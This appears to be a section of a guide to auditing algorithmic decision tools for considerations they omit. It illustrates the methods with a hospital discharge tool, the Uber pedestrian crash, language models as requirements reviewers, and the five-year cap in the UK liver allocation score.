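The auditor starts by writing the decision as a question that does not mention the tool. When the decision is about hospital discharge, the question could be "Who, if anyone, should go home earlier than planned today, and with what help?" The auditor can then consider options such as arranging a night nurse or sending nobody home early. "Which patients are least likely to come back?" would be too narrow, because it makes readmission the only consideration.

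The auditor next has to choose whom to ask. For the discharge decision, the panel needs people who make it (the bed manager and ward doctors), people who carry it out (ward nurses, pharmacists and community nurses), and people who live with the result (patients and their carers). It should also include someone to speak for the patients waiting in the emergency department and someone who knows the law. Judging by the Seagate figures, a seventh manager would probably add little, so the auditor should give the remaining places to different kinds of people. Staff who have worked with the tool for months already know its fields, so the panel should include some people who have never seen it.

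Each person then works alone, with the prompts in this order:

1. A blank page and the question, with no examples.
2. A warning that people usually miss about half of what matters to them, and a target. Bond and colleagues suggest asking for roughly as many items again.
3. Headings, such as the patient, people at home, other patients, staff, legal duties, and life after the first month.
4. Any existing list, such as a carers' checklist or the hospital's discharge policy, from which the person ticks whatever is relevant.

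The bed manager might first write that the patient is medically fit and unlikely to come back, that his medicines are ready, and that the bed will be free by noon. After the warning, she might add the shortage of community nurses. The heading "people at home" might prompt her to write that somebody has to get up with him at night. Existing lists come last because they work like the printed examples, and because people rely on them once they have them.

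The auditor then asks why each item matters. Suppose a doctor has written "lives with another adult" and, when asked why, explains that someone can help the patient to the toilet at night so that he doesn't fall. The doctor's concern is the patient's safety, and living with another adult is only one way to achieve it. The auditor also learns that the patient would rely on a helper, whose own sleep and health belong on the list. Software engineers have developed such questioning into goal and obstacle analysis, in which they also ask what could prevent each goal from being met.

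The group should meet only after this. Bond and colleagues warn that early discussion can draw people away from their own ideas and towards those they hear, so they recommend that members take turns offering one item at a time. A daughter may not want to tell her father's doctors that she would rather he stayed in hospital, so the auditor can let carers meet separately or read out their items without names.

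The final list should contain every item that anyone named, in common wording and without duplicates. A useful test for duplicates is whether one item could improve while the other got worse. The hours that a carer works and the carer's consent fail to merge on this test, because a willing daughter may still be exhausted. Part of the merged list might look like this:

| Consideration | Who might name it | Decision when merging |
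|---|---|---|
| The patient stays well after leaving | Doctor, bed manager, daughter | Combines "no readmission" with "Dad doesn't get ill again" |
| Hours of care that relatives must give | Daughter, ward nurse | Combines "nursing at home" with "looking after him day and night" |
| Whether the relative has agreed | Daughter, hospital lawyer | Separate from the hours |
| The relative's job and health in later months | Daughter | Kept, although only one person named it |
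| Whether the patient wants to go home | Patient, ward nurse | Separate from his medical fitness |
| How long the next patient waits for a bed | Emergency nurse | Kept as a benefit of early discharge |

The wording in the first row matters because "no readmission" is the tool's own target. If the auditor had used it as the common wording, the list would have left out patients who became ill at home and never returned to hospital.

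The auditor should record who named each item. At Seagate, three of the 39 objectives, including the only one about society, came from one executive each. Dropping items that only one person named would have removed objectives the rest of the group had overlooked. The number of such items also helps to estimate how many remain unnamed.

Each participant should receive the merged list with a note showing where their items went, as Bond and colleagues advise for public agencies. The auditor then dates the list and opens the tool. The auditor may well think of new considerations while reading the tool's documentation, and can add them in a separate column so anyone can tell which ones came from the tool.

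### Asking the people whom the decision affects

Two recent studies asked members of the public to anticipate the harms of AI systems, but neither directly tested whether the public finds harms that experts miss. *Beyond Bias Detection* (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research to support the claim that it does, including cases in which ordinary users found serious flaws in search engines, review sites and translation tools already in use.

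In their own study, 110 people recruited online examined descriptions of 13 government systems, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. For each system, participants said what the model might fail to consider and picked groups it might harm from a list. The researchers had separately identified vulnerable groups for each system. Participants picked at least one of these groups in 81.5% of responses, but on average they picked only 51.6% of them. A checklist therefore does not ensure that people will recognise every relevant item on it.

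Participants spotted harm to racial and ethnic minorities at least 86% of the time, but they picked out parental status in only 29% of the cases where the researchers thought it relevant. People who look after others seem easy to forget, which matters to an auditor looking for burdens on families.

The study could not show what the researchers had missed, because their list was the standard of comparison. Participants named some groups that the researchers had not listed for any system, such as veterans and married or unmarried people, and the researchers classed these answers as false positives. Some may have been careless guesses, but others may have been groups the researchers had overlooked. In an audit, the person who gave such an answer should have the chance to explain it.

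In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) developed a more structured method. A language model proposes a system's stakeholders and drafts short scenarios in which the system is biased in a particular way. Participants choose up to two harms from a fixed list for each scenario. The results go into a table with a row for each kind of stakeholder and a column for each source of bias. The researchers tried this with 251 students and 40 scenarios about medical diagnosis and hiring, and also had ChatGPT answer the questions.

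The table can help an auditor check that nobody has skipped a stakeholder, but the method restricts what participants can report. Its four stakeholders for medical diagnosis were the patient, marginalised patient groups, the developer and the healthcare institution. Nobody answered on behalf of a relative, and participants could not add harms to the list. The main table also kept only harms that at least half of the respondents chose, or the most popular ones if none reached half. For a diagnostic system used in place of human contact, 16% of respondents chose extra work for the patient as a harm. The majority rule removed this answer, and it returned only because a later statistical test showed that people chose it more often for this kind of bias than for others. A search for omissions should therefore keep minority answers, even though a majority rule suits a summary of opinion.

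One objection to involving affected people is the time and money it takes. Interviewing twelve people for an hour each and then holding a two-hour meeting with all of them would take 36 hours of their time, as well as the auditor's. That is a significant burden for a small hospital, though 36 hours is less than the 60 hours of care A's daughter would have to provide after one early discharge. Carers may also need payment, or somebody to sit with their relative while they attend.

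Another objection is that the participants may not be typical. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their online recruits often had no personal stake in the systems they judged, and Tantalaki and colleagues say the same of students who answered for patients and hospitals. The most overburdened carers are probably the least able to attend a workshop, so an auditor may have to telephone them in the evening. But when making a list, a varied group matters more than a representative one, because one carer is enough to add night-time lifting. Estimating how many carers it affects would require a representative sample.

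Jackson and colleagues found that age, gender, income, education and minority status did not predict how risky people thought a system was, and they suggest that participation should focus more on deliberation than on demographic balance. That finding is weak grounds for using a narrow panel in an audit, because two people can rate a discharge tool as equally risky while one is thinking of falls at home and the other of losing her job.

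Participants may also disagree. Patient A may be desperate to go home, his daughter may want him to stay until the weekend, and a woman in the emergency department may need his bed tonight. All three interests belong on the list, and the auditor should not put them to a vote, because staff would usually outnumber carers. Some items may deserve no weight, such as a relative's wish to protect an inheritance from the cost of a care home. The auditor can record the objection beside the item and let whoever is responsible for the discharge policy decide whether to remove it. That person should have to give a reason for removing it.

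## Finding missing requirements with methods from software engineering

The panel listed what a discharge decision should take into account, but an entry such as "whether the relative has agreed" doesn't specify what the software or the ward should do. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, what it must do and within what limits, turns aims into instructions called requirements. An example is "the tool shall not list a patient with a fever". Engineers collect the requirements in a specification, which programmers and testers work from.

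Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* counts missing requirements among the major sources of software failure and says they often result from poor anticipation of what could go wrong. A missing requirement is harder to find than a wrong one because there is no sentence to inspect. A nurse reading the specification would object if it allowed the tool to list patients with a temperature of 40°C, but she may find every line sensible and not notice that none mentions asking relatives. Testers can easily miss the gap too, since they check the software against the written requirements.

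### Goals and the obstacles to them

*Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) describes a step-by-step search for missing requirements. The search starts from a goal that the whole system, including its people, equipment and software, should achieve. The engineer divides the goal into sub-goals that together guarantee it, and keeps dividing until a single person, device or program can be responsible for each one. A sub-goal assigned to the software is a requirement, while one assigned to anyone or anything else is an assumption, which the engineer usually cannot enforce.

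First drafts of goals tend to be too optimistic. The engineer therefore negates each sub-goal and looks for circumstances that would make the negation true. Let *G* be the goal, *O* a suspected circumstance and *D* the known facts about the setting. *O* is an obstacle to *G* if it passes two tests:

1. *O* and *D* together imply that *G* fails.
2. *O* is consistent with *D*, so it could really happen.

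Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with an example based on a real aircraft incident. The goal was for reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, to be available whenever the plane was moving along the runway. The software was required to enable reverse thrust whenever the wheels were turning, on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway. Negating this assumption gives a plane that is moving while its wheels are still. Wheels can turn only if they are down, not blocked and not aquaplaning, and negating each of these conditions gives an obstacle. A reviewer who checked only the requirement would have found nothing wrong with it.

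The engineer can also check whether a list of obstacles is complete by supposing that none of them happens and asking whether the goal must then be met. In symbols, *D* together with not-*O*₁, not-*O*₂ and so on must imply *G*. The answer depends on what the engineer knows. For example, the three obstacles are a complete list only if wheels that are down, unblocked and not aquaplaning always turn.

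### Obstacle analysis of the discharge tool

For the discharge tool, one goal could be "every patient who goes home early gets the help they need there". The table divides this goal into three sub-goals and lists one obstacle to each.

| Sub-goal | Who is responsible | Obstacle | Possible new requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ward knows what help the patient needs | Ward nurse | The nurse watched him only by day, and he needs help at night | The tool lists nobody until a nurse has recorded both day and night needs |
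| A particular person has agreed to help | Bed manager | The record shows another adult at the address, but nobody has asked her | The tool shows "carer not asked" until someone enters an answer |
| That person helps for as long as necessary | The daughter | She hurts her back on the fourth day | The tool reminds a nurse to telephone on the third day and the fifth |

The third sub-goal is an assumption, because the hospital cannot control whether the daughter stays well. To find obstacles, the auditor asks what has to be true for her to get her father to the toilet at night. She has to be at home, wake up, and be strong enough to hold him. Reversing each condition gives an obstacle. She might work night shifts, sleep through his call, or have a bad back.

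Some suspected obstacles fail the second test. "The pharmacy is shut when he leaves" is not an obstacle if the hospital discharges people only while the pharmacy is open. The auditor should still confirm this with the ward, since a written rule may not describe what happens on a Friday evening.

The completeness check can turn up a new requirement. Suppose the daughter has agreed to help and is at home, awake and strong enough, but her father still falls on the way to the toilet. He may have decided not to ask for her help. Someone therefore needs to ask him, before he leaves, whether he will accept it.

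Van Lamsweerde and Letier also offer quicker, easier prompts that need no formal logic. When a person or program relies on a piece of information, the engineer asks whether that information could be unavailable, late, wrong, out of date, or confused with information about something else. For the field "lives with another adult", the engineer might ask whether the daughter moved out in March, or whether a clerk entered another patient's details. Van Lamsweerde and Letier warn that the prompts are much less accurate than the full method and don't guarantee a complete list.

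An obstacle can be handled in more than one way. If the daughter might be injured, the hospital could teach her to lift, give the night work to a nurse, arrange a replacement in case she is hurt, or accept the risk. Van Lamsweerde and Letier base this choice on an analysis of risks, costs and benefits, and warn that a new requirement may interfere with other goals. For example, a requirement to watch every patient overnight before listing him for discharge could delay discharges by a day, while someone in the emergency department waits for the bed. The auditor should therefore check whether each proposed requirement conflicts with others on the panel's list.

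### Evidence from the London ambulance failures

Van Lamsweerde and Letier's main evidence for their method comes from the London Ambulance Service's computerised dispatch system, which failed twice, in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals from the inquiry report and derived obstacles to each of the lowest-level goals.

One obstacle was that a crew might take a different ambulance from the one the computer had allocated. Crews could do this because the order printed at the station included the location of the incident. Possible remedies included removing the location from the printout, having the crew report the change, and letting crews choose the ambulance. According to van Lamsweerde and Letier, poor handling of this obstacle caused many of the reported failures. Their full set of obstacles covered the problems that occurred in both failures and many others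 that could have occurred.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because van Lamsweerde and Letier already had an account of what went wrong. Their analysis shows that the method can identify the causes of a real failure, but not how many of those causes a team would have found before the launch, or how long the team would have spent on obstacles that never mattered. They acknowledge that deciding when to stop isn't always easy, since dividing the work more finely reveals more detailed obstacles but takes longer.

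Obstacle analysis works best for finding the conditions under which a known aim fails, especially where a designer has assumed too much about how people behave. It is poor at finding aims missing from the list of goals, and it doesn't show how much weight each aim should have.

### The pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a place with no crosswalk. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, the system's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

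The software predicted where an object would go from its type and earlier positions. It assigned pedestrians a likely goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still predict that someone would cross, but only from their movements and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions with each switch. For most of that time it predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in case of false alarms.

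The missing requirement was one of several faults. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives three reasons why the software failed to predict the woman's path: it could not identify her as a pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, and it could not assign anyone the goal of jaywalking. Adding that goal for pedestrians might not have saved her, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the failure of the operator, who was distracted by her phone throughout the trip, to watch the road. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact.

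Uber knew that people jaywalk. It trained its operators to prepare for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they occasionally encountered them. But the company had not planned for jaywalking in its software.

Uber's driving record gave little warning of the gap. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the crash, they had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of these, and none of the 37 involved a moving Uber car hitting a pedestrian.

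With hindsight, obstacle analysis leads to the gap in a few steps. To avoid a pedestrian, the software has to predict that she will enter the car's path. The analysis negates this requirement, so that a pedestrian enters the path without the software predicting it. Anyone who knows that people cross between crosswalks can then describe how this might happen. The analysis would have needed somebody with the operators' knowledge, because an engineer working alone from the specification might have assumed that pedestrians use crosswalks.

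Uber later changed the software to account for jaywalking and to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version and reported to the NTSB that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That version also included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much difference the jaywalking requirement made.

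### Reading from another person's position

Software teams also search for faults by having several people read the specification. In checklist-based reading, each reader answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether every warning has a recipient and every number has a unit. New staff can use a checklist right away, and it helps them find the kinds of faults its writers have met before, but it can miss others. For example, a checklist for hospital software might include a question about whether every patient on the list has a diagnosis but none about anyone at home. Readers may also fail to apply a good checklist fully, much as participants in Jackson and colleagues' study overlooked about half of the relevant groups on the list they were given.

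In perspective-based reading, each reader takes the role of someone who will rely on the specification and uses it to produce something that person would need. A tester might write test cases, and a trainer might write a lesson. This is meant to expose gaps, because readers will notice when information they need for the task is missing. If a trainer at Uber had tried to write a lesson on which pedestrians the self-driving car would anticipate, they would have had to ask about jaywalkers.

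For the discharge tool, one reader could write a timetable for the daughter's first 24 hours at home with her father. At two in the morning he needs the toilet, and she has to know how to lift him and who to call if he falls. If neither the tool nor the discharge procedure provides this information, the reader has found a gap.

The choice of positions determines what this method can find. Reviewers who read only as user, designer and tester would probably still overlook the daughter, because the user of the discharge tool is the bed manager. A doctor who imagines being the daughter may also misjudge her situation, for example by assuming she can take a week off work. Someone who has been a carer is a better choice for the exercise.

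### Hazard analysis

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, analysts first list the losses that people are not willing to accept, such as a death or a serious injury. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information the controller gets back. For each action a controller can take, they consider four ways it could lead to a loss.

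In the discharge example, the bed manager's action is to approve an early discharge with a package of home nursing.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| She doesn't take it when it is needed | A patient who is ready to leave stays, and someone seriously ill waits in the emergency department |
| She takes it when it does harm | A patient goes home to a daughter who cannot lift him |
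| She takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | He gets home at nine in the evening, after the community nurses have finished |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The nursing ends after three days, but he needs it for ten |

The analysts then ask what could cause each of these. In the third row, the tool may have ranked the patient correctly, the manager may have followed its advice, and the nurses may have worked their full shift. The harm comes from the timing, which nobody was responsible for checking. STPA is useful for problems like this, in which every part works as intended.

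The diagram also shows what the controller never learns. The bed manager hears when patients return to the hospital, but not when a daughter has stopped sleeping. An auditor who noticed this gap could recommend a follow-up call.

STPA can produce a long list of unsafe actions without showing which are likely, so analysts need other evidence to rank them. Its results also depend on which losses the team lists in the first step. If the team lists only harm to patients, it will treat the daughter's exhaustion as a possible cause of her father's fall and will have no reason to record it as a harm in itself.

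### Language models as reviewers

An auditor might ask a language model what a specification is missing, since a model can read one in seconds. *Two Truths and A Lie* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could find faults in 13 requirements for a robotic device for the International Space Station. Three members of the research team independently judged each requirement on qualities such as clarity, correctness and completeness, then agreed on a single set of answers. Each model reviewed the same requirements 100 times, with a description of the project but no worked examples.

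The table gives the median results for six of the models. A false alarm is a fault that the model reported but the experts did not.

| Model | Faults found | Faults missed | False alarms, as a share of sound items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 100% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 53% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 60% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 73% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 67% | 11% |

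(The paper's abstract credits the best Anthropic model with finding 47% of faults, but in the detailed results that figure belongs to GPT-5.)

The experts had marked about 30 faults among 117 judgements. A typical run of Claude Opus 4.7 therefore found about 10 real faults and raised about 10 false alarms, while GPT-5 found about 14 and raised about 21. GPT-5.5 did little better than chance, since a reviewer who flagged a quarter of the items at random would find about a quarter of the faults. Results also varied between runs of the same model. Claude Opus 4.7 found between 13% and 50% of the faults, depending on the run.

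Claude Opus 4.7 missed a median of 50% of the completeness faults, with individual runs missing anywhere from none to all of them. The published rates imply that only two of the 13 requirements had a completeness fault, so this figure is weak evidence of how the model would do on other documents. Shefa and colleagues also emphasise that the model never detected an unnecessary requirement, but the rates imply that there was only one to detect. The correctness finding has a firmer basis because there were nine faults, of which the model typically missed eight.

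The models generally did better on a second set of 20 requirements, which students without training had written in 20 minutes. GPT-5 found 61% of the faults in that set and wrongly flagged about 3% of the sound items. The models may therefore be more useful for cleaning up a rough draft than for checking a careful one. The newest models tested came out in April 2026. Later ones may do better, although newer models did not always beat older ones from the same company.

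This test counts a written requirement as complete if it contains enough detail, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can find a missing requirement. "The tool shall warn the bed manager" is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the warning is about. But the test judges each sentence separately, so a specification with no sentence about carers could pass.

Habib, Graziotin and Wagner (2025) came closer to the auditor's problem in *ReqBrain*. They trained small language models to write requirements, and some training examples asked for whatever was missing from an incomplete set. Their best model scored 89% on an automatic measure of how closely its output resembled human-written requirements. A well-phrased requirement can resemble a human one without filling any gap, so the score does not show what share of the gaps the model found. Habib and colleagues also report that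 human evaluators confirmed the tool's effectiveness, but they leave it to experts to accept, change or reject each suggestion.

One of their sample outputs shows why the experts are needed. In it, an anti-lock braking system releases and reapplies the brakes on every wheel except the one that is spinning, but real anti-lock brakes act on a wheel that is about to lock. The sentence follows the standard format for a requirement, and a reader who didn't know about brakes could easily approve it.

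An auditor can still use a language model as an extra source of suggestions once the panel has finished its own list. Discussing a false alarm takes a few minutes, which is worthwhile if the model adds even one real consideration. Running the model several times would probably find more missing considerations than running it once, but it would also produce more false alarms. If the model finds nothing missing, the auditor should not treat that as evidence that the specification is complete.

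### Interests that nobody has stated

*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) gives a reason to expect language models to do badly on needs that people have never put into words. Engineers call this tacit knowledge, which people don't mention because they don't realise they have it or struggle to explain it. Models answer more accurately on subjects that appear often in their training data, and unwritten needs hardly appear there. This is a prediction based on how models learn, not a test result.

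The prediction probably applies less to carers in general, because people have written a great deal about them, and a model could well suggest adding them to the list. But it would have no access to the fact that A's daughter starts a new job on Monday. An interview might reveal this, though having software conduct it does not remove the difficulty. In an experiment Breaux and Singhal describe, AI interviewers questioning simulated stakeholders made mistakes similar to those of human interviewers.

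The other methods have a related limit. Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe the usual standard in goal-based requirements engineering, by which a specification is complete if it meets all the stated goals. Suppose the hospital's only stated goals are that patients stay well and beds become free. A daughter who gave up her job to nurse her father, and did it perfectly, would obstruct neither goal, so an analyst using obstacle analysis would count her care as part of the solution.

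Asking why a requirement exists can reveal an unwritten goal, but usually one held by the people who wanted the requirement. The auditor should therefore begin these analyses with the panel's full list, including items that only one person named. If "the relative's job and health in later months" is one of the goals, the daughter's resignation becomes an obstacle, and the auditor can ask what the hospital should do to prevent it.

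## Comparing the list with what the tool represents

Once the panel's list is complete and dated, the auditor can open the tool, look for each item and record exactly where it appears.

### The gap table

The gap table has one row for each consideration on the list. Four columns cover the tool's target, constraints, inputs and display. Two more record the time horizon, which is how long the tool keeps counting, and the people whose outcomes it counts. Part of the table for the discharge tool might look like this:

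| Consideration | Target | Constraint | Input | Display | Time horizon | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient stays well after leaving | Emergency return only | No fever | Age, diagnoses, earlier admissions | Percentage and rank | 30 days | The patient |
| Hours of care that relatives must give | None | None | "Lives with another adult" | None | None | Nobody |
| Whether the relative has agreed | None | None | None | None | None | Nobody |
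| The relative's job and health in later months | None | None | None | None | None | Nobody |
| How long the next patient waits for a bed | None | None | None | None | None | Nobody |

The last three rows are empty, so the tool omits those considerations. The tool uses the consideration in the second row only as an input to predict something else. The first row is filled in, but its horizon column shows a 30-day limit.

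Each entry should give the field name, rule or document that supports it, so that others can check it. If the auditor could not find out whether the tool represents a consideration, the entry should be "unknown", because "none" would mean that the tool omits it.

### Where the evidence comes from

The best evidence of a tool's target is the training label, the recorded outcome that the developer trained the model to predict. What staff call the tool is much weaker evidence. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide to auditing health-care algorithms, describes a team who can say only that their tool predicts "risk", although the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts a year's medical costs.

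The label's definition usually also gives the time horizon. To establish which people the tool counts, the auditor needs to know whose outcomes the label records and whom the developer excluded from the data. Constraints may be in the code or in an eligibility policy that staff apply before the tool runs. A data dictionary or the form that staff fill in shows the inputs. To see which display staff use, the auditor should sit beside a bed manager on a working morning, because a manual may describe a screen that nobody opens. Procurement papers show what the hospital asked for, which later helps the auditor judge whether an omission was deliberate.

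Much of this comparison can be done without the tool's code. For example, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* is a methods paper on the score that allocates donated livers in the UK. It gives the outcome the score predicts, the point at which the score stops counting that outcome, and the patients excluded from the data.

### Changing one fact at a time

An auditor who can run the tool but not read its code can use the single-change test to fill in part of the input column. The auditor enters a test case, records the output, changes one fact and runs the case again. Suppose changing patient A from "lives with another adult" to "lives alone" raises his predicted risk of readmission from 6% to 9%. The field is therefore an input, and having a daughter at home counts in favour of early discharge. The auditor might next try to change the care he needs from 60 hours to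 6, and find that the tool has no field for it.

Patients can use this test too. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* how Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with several genetic conditions, tried to understand the liver score. Health service staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand an explanation. She then found a web calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, which showed her how the score treated younger patients.

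If changing a fact changes the output, the tool uses that fact, but this doesn't show that it gives weight to the welfare of the person the fact describes. An unchanged output is weaker evidence about whether the tool uses the fact, because the fact may affect the output only in combination with others or above some threshold. The auditor should therefore repeat each change on several different cases. Some changes also create implausible patients, such as a 20-year-old with the medical history of a 70-year-old, and the tool's output for them may mean little.

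### Why the target comes before the inputs

A predictive model gives weight to an input only as far as it helps predict the target, so the inputs are a poor place for an auditor to start, even though developers publish them and they are easy to compare with a list. If the hospital added the daughter's 60 hours as an input to the discharge tool, the tool might use them as it already uses "lives with another adult", and list her father even earlier.

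Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compare a tool's actual target with its ideal target, which is what it should be predicting. Their procedure, applied to the discharge tool, goes like this:

1. Ask which variable the tool predicts, and keep asking until the answer is a column in a dataset. Here it is an emergency return within 30 days.
2. Ask what decision the prediction informs. The bed manager uses it to choose who goes home early.
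3. State what would be most useful to know for that decision. It might be how much better or worse things would go, for everyone affected, if this patient left today.
4. Write the tool's name, the ideal target, the actual target and the risk of bias in four columns.

The playbook includes a mobility score that hospitals use to decide where patients should go after discharge. Its ideal target is whether someone can live at home without help, and its actual target is physical mobility and daily activities. Obermeyer and colleagues rate the risk of bias as high because the same loss of mobility does more harm to people with little money.

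An ideal target also has to be made measurable. For a hospital's emergency triage system, Obermeyer and colleagues asked doctors and experienced nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, then worked with others to translate the answers into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the records.

The playbook mainly addresses bias between groups of patients, so its four columns can miss a burden on somebody else. Even the ideal target for the mobility score concerns only the patient. An auditor who writes the ideal target from the panel's full list is less likely to leave out the daughter again.

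### How the UK liver score works

The Transplant Benefit Score is an example of a tool whose actual target falls short of the ideal one. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the score on 20 March 2018. Before that, it offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by need.

The score determines who gets the first offer of most livers from donors who have died from brain injury. When one becomes available, a statistical model called M1 estimates how long each compatible patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant, and a second model, M2, estimates how long they would survive with that liver. The score is M2 minus M1, in days, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. If that patient's doctors decline it, the offer goes to the patient with the next highest score.

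The original M1 came from 4,827 registrations on the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, and M2 from 3,484 transplants in the same period. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the score combines 21 facts about the patient, including age, with seven about the donor.

Both predictions stop at five years, so survival beyond that point does not affect the score. If *S*₁(*t*) is the chance of being alive *t* years after a transplant, and *S*₀(*t*) is the chance without one, the score is the area between the two curves from *t* = 0 to *t* = 5. Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five years of data were readily available and longer-term data were not.

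### What the five-year cap removes

This example uses two invented patients whose survival times are known exactly. The younger would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, and the older would live 1 year without and 15 with. The table shows how much each gains from a transplant when the score counts different numbers of years.

| Years counted | Younger patient's gain | Older patient's gain | Who gets the offer |
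|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Older |
| 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Older |
| 17 | 17 − 3 = 14 | 15 − 1 = 14 | Tie |
| 20 | 20 − 3 = 17 | 15 − 1 = 14 | Younger |
| No limit | 35 − 3 = 32 | 15 − 1 = 14 | Younger |

A five-year cap removes 30 of the younger patient's 32 extra years and 10 of the older patient's 14, leaving gains of two and four years. Both patients would survive the full five years with the liver, so their capped gains differ only in how soon each would die without it. A ten-year cap adds five years to each gain and leaves the order the same. A longer cap changes the order only if it extends well into the years when only the younger patient would still be alive after a transplant.

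The real score behaves similarly. Narayanan and colleagues put expected survival with a transplant at about 4.5 of the five years for most groups of patients, so M2 hardly affects the ranking. The developers had meant M2 to be the main improvement over the old system, which considered only need.

### The 2015 warning and the 2024 study

A patient group pointed out the problem in an official consultation in 2015, three years before the score came into use. To see it, the group needed only the definition of the target, not the code. Narayanan and colleagues quote the group as objecting that the cap led the model to underestimate the years younger patients would gain, and that the model did not account for how many years are lost when a young person dies. The group also mentioned the effect of long waits on careers and families.

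A 2024 modelling study measured the effect using the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh, together with representative synthetic data. Older and younger patients had the same median severity, 56 on the standard UK measure (UKELD), but the benefit score was almost twice as high for older patients.

| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
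| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

(The scores differ slightly from the subtracted survival times because each figure is a separate median.)

Almost all of the gap comes from the first row, where the groups differ by 598 days, compared with 26 in the second. The study also found that older patients could score high enough to make an offer likely with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the waiting list, while many younger patients needed one above 60.

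The cap may not be the only thing that disadvantages younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues accept the prediction that younger patients live longer without a transplant, but according to the 2024 study, biases in the waiting-list data may limit its accuracy. Doctors used to give livers to the sickest patients first, so the records don't show how long those patients would have lived without a transplant. The original M1 used statistical weights to correct for this. It also had few patients to learn from beyond two years, because most had left the list by then. If M1 overestimates how long younger patients would live without a transplant, that error adds to the disadvantage from the cap.

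Age was one of the score's inputs throughout. An auditor who ticked "patient's age" on a list of inputs would have found nothing missing.

### The case for the score

There is an argument for a short horizon. The older patient in the example will probably die within a year, while the younger one has three years in which another liver may become available. Giving tonight's liver to the older patient could save both. This argument depends on the younger patient reaching the top of the list in time, which becomes less likely if new patients with higher scores keep joining.

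Mortality on the waiting list fell significantly after the change, with no harm to survival after transplants, according to the developers' own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives later figures. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults on the non-emergency list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining. The share was 6% in the scheme's first year, rose to 12% in the year the pandemic began, and has since been about 8%.

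This is a real benefit, but the score may not be its only cause. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that better estimates of need, or the move from regional to national sharing, explain the improvement. The measure also counts a death at 30 and a death at 65 equally, so it could improve even if younger patients did worse.

Patients can also get a liver without a high score. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) sets out the order of offers. Patients who will die soon without a transplant come first, followed by several special groups, and the score applies only after them. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped follow a separate route, in which the transplant centre chooses the patient. The British Liver Trust, a charity, says about half of all donor livers come from the type of donor the score covers, which suggests that the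 other route is about as large. But surgeons use far fewer of the livers on that route, which accounted for 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants (26%) in the scheme's first 90 months.

A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that people under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it was wrong to claim that nobody under 40 could receive a liver through the score. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so, and another 285 had received one by other routes. These figures disprove the claim about people under 40, but judging whether younger patients get a fair share would also require knowing how many were waiting and how ill they were. About two-thirds of this age group's transplants came by the other routes, so any change to those routes would affect them heavily.

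### A separate fault with cancer

The liver score had another fault, which an auditor should not confuse with the cap. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) reported that, among patients who were otherwise alike, the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for those with cancer than for those without. Patients predicted to survive longer on the list get a lower score, and for most of the scheme's first three years people with cancer rarely received a liver through it.

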